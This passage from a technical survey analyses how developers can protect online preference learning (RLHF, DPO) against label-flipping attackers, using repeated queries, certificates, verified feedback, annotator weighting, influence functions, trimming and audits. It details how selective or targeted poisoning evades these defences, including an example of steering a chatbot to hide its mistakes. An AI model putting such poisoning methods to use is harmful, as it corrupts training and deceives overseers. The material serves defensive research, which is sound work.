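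Random questions protect common preferences better than rare ones. Suppose eight false labels have ended targeted questions about a behaviour that appears in 1% of pairs. About 33 random questions will still involve it, more than the 21 honest labels needed to restore the right majority. If the behaviour appears in 0.1% of pairs, only about three random questions will involve it.

They also work mainly against attackers who have left or who handle only some of the labels. In the 1% case, an attacker who still sees every label can keep the wrong answer ahead with about three more flips. Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising among several query rules instead, which would make it harder to design inputs for any one of them. But an attacker who flips labels can still wait to see which pair the learner has picked.

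### Asking influential questions again

A developer can calculate vᵀH⁻¹v for every label and ask labellers again about the pairs with the highest values. If a direction has five labels, adding ten reduces the effect of a single flip from 0.8 to 0.27. Adding 45 instead of ten reduces it to 0.08, the same as in a well-covered direction. Sending the most influential tenth of 10,000 pairs to two more labellers adds 2,000 labels, or 20%.

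Collecting several labels for the same pair reduces errors most when the preference is clear. Suppose one labeller in ten is an attacker who always picks the worse answer, and the developer assigns labellers at random. On a pair that splits honest people 95 to 5, a single label is wrong 14.5% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 5.7% of the time. On a pair that splits them 55 to 45, a single label and a majority of three are each wrong about 51% of the time. Even with no attacker, settling that pair to the 95% margin would take about 740 labels. Developers would do better to repeat influential questions that have a clear answer and accept some errors on near-ties.

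Zhao and Jun repeat questions for a different reason. One of their algorithms stops trying to settle a pair once its winner seems clear. It then asks all the questions from its main rounds again and fits the final model only to the new answers, because their confidence bound doesn't hold when earlier answers have influenced the choice of questions. The second pass doubles the number of labels from those rounds.

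Repeating the questions would also remove the direct effect of false labels from the first pass, although those labels could still influence which questions the algorithm repeats. If an attacker had ended the questioning about a pair after eight labels, the second pass would include only those eight questions. If the true preference is 70%, honest answers to them would give the right majority about 81% of the time. An attacker who is still present would have to flip labels again to prevent that.

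## Protecting and checking a running loop

Asking influential questions again protects individual labels. A developer can also protect the whole loop by calculating the worst possible damage beforehand, checking some of the feedback, or limiting what any one person can see and change. Learners such as AA-RUCB, RCDB and R-P2R have built-in defences, but most of the measures below can be added to an existing system.

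### A limit on any adaptive attacker

Bose and colleagues calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the average damage an attacker can do in the long run. It covers an attacker who watches every step of training and reacts in any way. The calculation treats the attack as a decision problem:

1. The state is the learner's current parameters, θ.
2. The attacker's action is to pick a false data point z from a permitted set.
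3. With probability ε the learner receives z, and otherwise it receives honest data.
4. The learner's usual update turns θ into θ′.
5. The damage at each step is ℓ(θ), for instance the error of the current estimate.

The developer then picks any function λ that assigns a number to each θ, and finds the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + (average of λ(θ′)) − λ(θ)

over all parameters and all permitted false points. The long-run average damage can't be higher than this. After enough steps the distribution of θ settles down, so λ has the same average before and after an update. The two λ terms then cancel, which leaves the average damage, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

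Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, but some limits are much tighter than others. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, which make the search for a good λ manageable.

### The certificate for a running average

Suppose a learner keeps an estimate θ of the average of honest data, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It moves θ 1% of the way towards each new point z, so θ′ = 0.99θ + 0.01z. The attacker supplies 5% of the points and can report any value from −4 to 4. The damage is the squared error, θ².

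With λ(θ) = aθ², the expression becomes

−(0.0199a − 1)θ² + 0.00099a·zθ + 0.0001a(0.05z² + 0.95)

It has a maximum only if a is above about 50.3. The worst z is 4 or −4, and a ≈ 87 gives the lowest limit, 0.0558. For comparison, these are the long-run squared errors under particular attacks:

| Attacker | Squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 |
| Sends 4 or −4 at random | 0.0088 |
| Always sends 4 | 0.0486 |
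| Sends 4 when the estimate is positive and −4 when it is negative | About 0.0493 |
| Limit from the certificate | 0.0558 |

The attacker in the fourth row follows the learner's estimate and does as much damage as any attacker can. The certificate is only about 13% above that damage. A fixed rule does nearly as much damage, because a steady push soon keeps the estimate on one side of zero. Following the estimate matters more if the attacker supplies only 0.5% of the points. The fixed rule then adds 0.0008 to the squared error and the adaptive attack adds 0.0017, because random drift often carries the estimate across zero and the adaptive attacker pushes it further in that direction.

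The gap between the second and third rows depends on whether the false data shift the average or only add noise. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) uses the same distinction to classify attackers who know the current model and divide a budget between these two effects.

For this problem, Bose and colleagues propose adding random noise to each update as a defence. In the formula above, extra noise can only raise the limit, and it also raises the true worst-case error. Yet they report that the defence did significantly better than no defence in a 20-dimensional test, which is hard to explain from the update rule. Their formula for the error without an attack also leaves out the randomness of honest data, so it would give the learner here an error of zero instead of 0.0050.

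### Images and helpfulness scores

Bose and colleagues also tested certificates on image classifiers that separate two categories, such as handwritten ones and sevens. Each was a linear classifier that learned from 30 features a pretrained network extracted from each image. The attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the data. The researchers used other pairs of categories to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero. Of the three attacks they tried, two followed the gradient of the damage and one flipped the label of an arbitrary example. The damage always stayed below the certified bound. Poorly chosen settings had worse certificates and were also easier to attack, so a developer could use certificates to choose settings before training.

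The last experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human scores from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A linear model learned to predict these scores from 30 text features. This experiment is the closest to preference learning, but it used scores for single answers rather than comparisons, and no language model was trained on the result.

The certificates also assume that honest data have the same distribution whatever the learner does. In online RLHF, the honest pairs come from the current model, so an attacker can change them by influencing the model. The general theorem allows for this, because θ can affect the next update in any way. Applying it requires describing which pairs each version of the model produces, and nobody has done that for a language model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) can certify a given model and training algorithm, but it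 assumes an attacker who knows both the data and the training process, which fits a dataset collected in advance better than a loop.

### Feedback the attacker can't change

A developer can collect some feedback through a channel that the attacker can't reach. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) let a bandit algorithm request a limited number of verified rewards. A verified reward is uncorrupted, but it can still be far from the average by chance. In preference learning, the equivalent is a label from a trusted person, who may disagree with most other people.

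Their simplest algorithm verifies every reward until it is confident which arm is best. It then plays that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback. The attacker can corrupt every unverified reward without any effect. The expected number of checks is of the order

Σ (log T)/Δ²

where the sum runs over the losing arms and Δ is each arm's disadvantage. With nine losing arms, each 0.2 worse than the best, and a million rounds, that is about 3,100 checks, leaving out constants. Extending the run to 100 million rounds adds a third, while halving the disadvantages quadruples the total. Regret has the same order as without an attack. Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this with fewer than the order of log T checks.

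A strict limit on the number of checks weakens the guarantee. With K arms, T rounds and B checks, an attacker with an unlimited budget can force regret of order T√(K/B) on some problems. For ten arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, that is about 32,000. The hard problems are those whose arms differ by only about 0.03, too little for 10,000 checks to tell them apart. If the attacker also has a limited budget C and must act before the learner chooses, another algorithm from the same paper has a regret bound that stops growing once C reaches about 32,000 in this example, ignoring logarithmic factors.

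Ignoring later feedback is reasonable when choosing among fixed search engines, but for a language model it would mean ending preference training. Rangi and colleagues also have a version of UCB that keeps mixing verified and unverified rounds, with the same order of checks and regret. But language models have no short list of arms, so a developer would need trusted labels on each kind of behaviour that matters, and on new answers as the model changes.

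### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Trusted results can also show which annotators to believe. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study annotators who exaggerate to pull the model towards their own taste. Each annotator reports a probability that one answer is better, and the system trains on the weighted average of the reports. It later learns which answer customers really preferred, and multiplies each annotator's weight by

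1 − α × (average squared error of the annotator's reports)

An annotator who believes the probability is 80% minimises their expected squared error by reporting 80%, so one who wants as much weight as possible has no reason to exaggerate. Hao and Duan prove that the system's regret compared with the best single annotator grows as √T over T rounds. A plain average or median can have regret proportional to T.

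A malicious annotator may accept a lower weight. With five annotators and 100 rounds, the formula sets α to about 0.12. Suppose the first answer in every pair wins with probability 80%, and honest annotators report this. A saboteur who always reports 20% ends with about 1% of an honest annotator's weight. A saboteur who reports 20% only on the 2% of pairs that concern the targeted behaviour, and is honest on the rest, keeps about 92% of that weight. The weighting therefore removes careless or constantly hostile annotators but hardly affects a selective one.

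The method also needs true outcomes in every round. If these come from users' ratings, an attacker who can falsify the ratings can make honest annotators lose weight. Hao and Duan's simulations don't test this, because both the preferences and the outcomes were generated at random. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also aims to make honest reporting the best strategy for self-interested labellers, but in its setting each labeller judges a set of examples fixed in advance.

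Some annotators give bad labels just to save effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them as people who sometimes pick at random, and proposes checking whether annotators agree with themselves. This catches guessing but misses a saboteur who follows a fixed rule, because that saboteur's labels are consistent.

Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result even without an attack. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters annotators to improve security is therefore also changing whose values the model learns.

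### Finding the labels that do harm

Influence functions help find bad labels rather than bad annotators. They estimate how the model's error on a trusted validation set would change if one training label counted slightly more. The calculation extends the earlier formula for how far a flip moves the model's weights. It takes the movement caused by a label, H⁻¹ times that label's gradient, and estimates whether that movement raises or lowers the validation error.

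Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made influence functions practical for reward models based on language models, partly by compressing each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They trained on 15,000 comparisons, flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test and 4.17% to favour more flattering answers in another. Influence functions detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did. In the original dataset, without added flips, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. A developer would do better to have a second person check flagged labels than to delete them, since about half may be right.

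The validation sets were designed for the bias in question. The one for flattery had only 171 comparisons, and the winning answer in each was helpful and objective. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's target can't make such a set, and a general set may contain almost no examples of the targeted behaviour. In a running loop, the developer would also have to recalculate the scores and add new validation examples as the model's answers change.

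### Removing the pairs with the most influence

Trim-K DPO needs no trusted labels. Yang and colleagues score each pair by how far flipping its label would shift the gradient. For a log-linear policy, this score stays the same throughout training and doesn't depend on whether the label has been flipped. If the developer expects at most K flips, Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

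Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score among the pairs that remain. At any weights in the permitted region, the gradient differs from the one that the full, honest dataset would give by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term accounts for the loss of honest information, and the second for flips among the remaining pairs. With N = 100,000, K = 1,000, S = 150 and δ = 0.12, the limit is about 0.0039. But K flips can shift ordinary DPO's gradient by at most S/N, or 0.0015. The formula for Trim-K includes S/N, so Trim-K can never have a better guarantee than ordinary DPO. Trimming can still help if the removed pairs resemble the rest, because little honest information is lost.

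The main experiments used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, which Yang and colleagues describe as a stress test. The table shows how far the trained policy was from one trained on honest labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 candidate answers. The penalty discourages moving far from the reference policy's weights.

| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
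|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. The correction for random noise was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement under the targeted attack, and trimming lowers the divergence by a further 9%. In smaller tests on three datasets with only 5% of labels flipped, the penalised methods ended up two to three times as far from the honest policy as ordinary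 DPO.

The guarantee covers every set of up to K flips in one fixed dataset. When applied to the second round of iterative DPO, it compares the result with what training on honest labels for that round's pairs would give, but the first round's flips have already influenced those pairs. It doesn't compare the result with that of a run that had honest labels from the start, which would have produced different pairs and a different reference policy.

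Trimming can also fail within a single round. In the earlier example of a chatbot that hides its mistakes, 1,980 pairs contained one answer that hid a mistake and one that didn't, and the attacker flipped 792 labels so that 60% favored hiding. Suppose these pairs all have the same score and every other pair has a lower one. With K = 792, Trim-K removes 792 of them without regard to their labels. About 60% of the remaining 1,188 labels still favor hiding, so the exact DPO solution barely changes.

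### Delays, secrecy and limits on accounts

Other measures restrict what an attacker can see or do:

| Measure | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed updates | Quick news of whether the flips worked | The pairs and their labels | Training on answers from an older model |
| Hidden query rule | Reliable prediction of the next pair | The pair, once it arrives | Less outside scrutiny of the system |
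| Cap per account | The ability to change many labels from one account | Flips spread over many accounts | More annotators to recruit and train |
| Random audits | The ability to flip labels without risk | Everything else | Trusted labels |

Delays deprive an attacker of the information that usually helps it least. The loss in performance can be small. In tests by Lanchantin and colleagues, refreshing the model every ten steps instead of every step lowered the win rate by only 1.5 points. The best reason for a delay may be that it leaves time to check labels before the model trains on them, but a dishonest platform can use that time to look through the whole batch before choosing which labels to flip.

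**Keeping the query rule secret** hinders attackers who plan each phase in advance, as in the observation-free attacks, because they need to know the learner's settings. It doesn't stop the simplest attacks, which work on any bandit with logarithmic regret. Real randomness in the choice of pairs, for example from mixing in random questions, gives better protection against pre-action attackers.

**Caps on ratings per account** are most useful when people choose their own prompts. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 200 upvotes were enough to plant false claims. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need 20 accounts instead of one. A company that removes users' identities before training, as Anthropic says it does, would have to apply the cap first.

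When the developer assigns pairs at random, the attacker's share of the labels matters more than the number of labels per account. In the chatbot example, the attacker has to reverse half of the votes for admitting mistakes to raise the vote for hiding them to 60%, which means controlling about half of all labels. With 100,000 labels and a cap of 50 labels per account, that takes about 1,000 of the 2,000 accounts. Caps don't restrict a dishonest platform or AI judge, which can change everyone's labels.

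### How many labels an audit needs

In a random audit, a trusted person judges a sample of pairs again without seeing the recorded labels. Disagreement alone proves nothing, because honest people disagree too. Suppose they do so on 25% of pairs, and an attacker flips a share f of all labels at random. Each flip turns agreement into disagreement and the reverse, so the chance of disagreement on a flipped pair rises from 25% to 75%. The overall rate becomes

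0.25 + 0.5f

To detect the change 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of checks has to be about

(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.25 and p₁ is the rate under attack.

| Labels flipped | Rate of disagreement | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 480 |
| 5% | 27.5% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 25.5% | 46,600 |
| 0.5% | 25.25% | 186,000 |

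Halving the share of flips roughly quadruples the number of checks needed. The developer also has to know the honest disagreement rate precisely. If new prompts are harder and honest disagreement rises to 26%, the audit can't distinguish this from an attack on 2% of labels. Having two trusted people judge each audited pair would provide a current baseline, but it would require twice as many judgments.

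An audit needs far fewer checks if the developer knows where to look. In the earlier example with 100,000 labels, the attacker flipped 600, all on the 2,000 pairs where one answer admits a mistake and the other hides it. Honest people prefer the admission 80% of the time, so each flip raises the chance that a check disagrees with the label from 20% to 80%. Across the whole dataset, the disagreement rate rises only from 25% to 25.36%, and detecting that increase takes about 90,000 checks. On the targeted pairs alone, the rate rises from 32% to 50%, and detecting it takes only 44 checks.

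The developer won't usually know the target, but can test many possibilities. Testing 100 kinds of behaviour while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% raises the requirement to about 118 checks each, or 11,800 in all. This is still about an eighth as many as the general audit needs, provided that the attacker's target is on the list and the developer can find enough relevant pairs. Since flips in the first rounds of iterative DPO can do the most lasting damage, it makes sense to do more of the checks in those rounds.

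Auditing individual annotators works well when the false labels come from a few people. Suppose one annotator in 20 flips 30% of their labels at random, or 1.5% of the total. Their disagreement rate is 40%, which takes about 57 checks to detect. Auditing all 20 annotators this way takes 1,140 checks, compared with about 20,800 for an audit of the whole dataset, but it would also flag about one honest annotator on average. Capping the number of labels per account makes an attacker use more accounts, but leaves less evidence against each one. With a cap of 50, no account would have the 57 labels this test needs.

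Checking annotators takes fewer questions when the answers are clear. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiding test questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary tasks. If honest annotators get such questions right 95% of the time, a 12-question test that allows two mistakes catches an annotator who flips 30% of labels about 79% of the time and wrongly flags only 2% of honest annotators. An annotator who lies only about a particular behaviour will pass unless some of the questions concern that behaviour.

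When annotators earn a bonus for passing a test, extra checks improve their work only slowly. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' model, the employer's loss from not observing effort shrinks as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked labels. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks reduces the loss by a factor of about 14. In the related model in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the same increase reduces the loss by a factor of 100 if pay rises in proportion to measured quality. Both results concern people who want to earn more for less effort, but a saboteur may not care about the bonus.

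An audit fails if the attacker knows which labels the developer will check. The developer should choose the sample only after the labels are final, and keep its own copy of the labels. If the labelling platform is suspect, the developer should send the pairs to the trusted labellers some other way. Otherwise, the platform could falsify their answers to match the labels it has already flipped.
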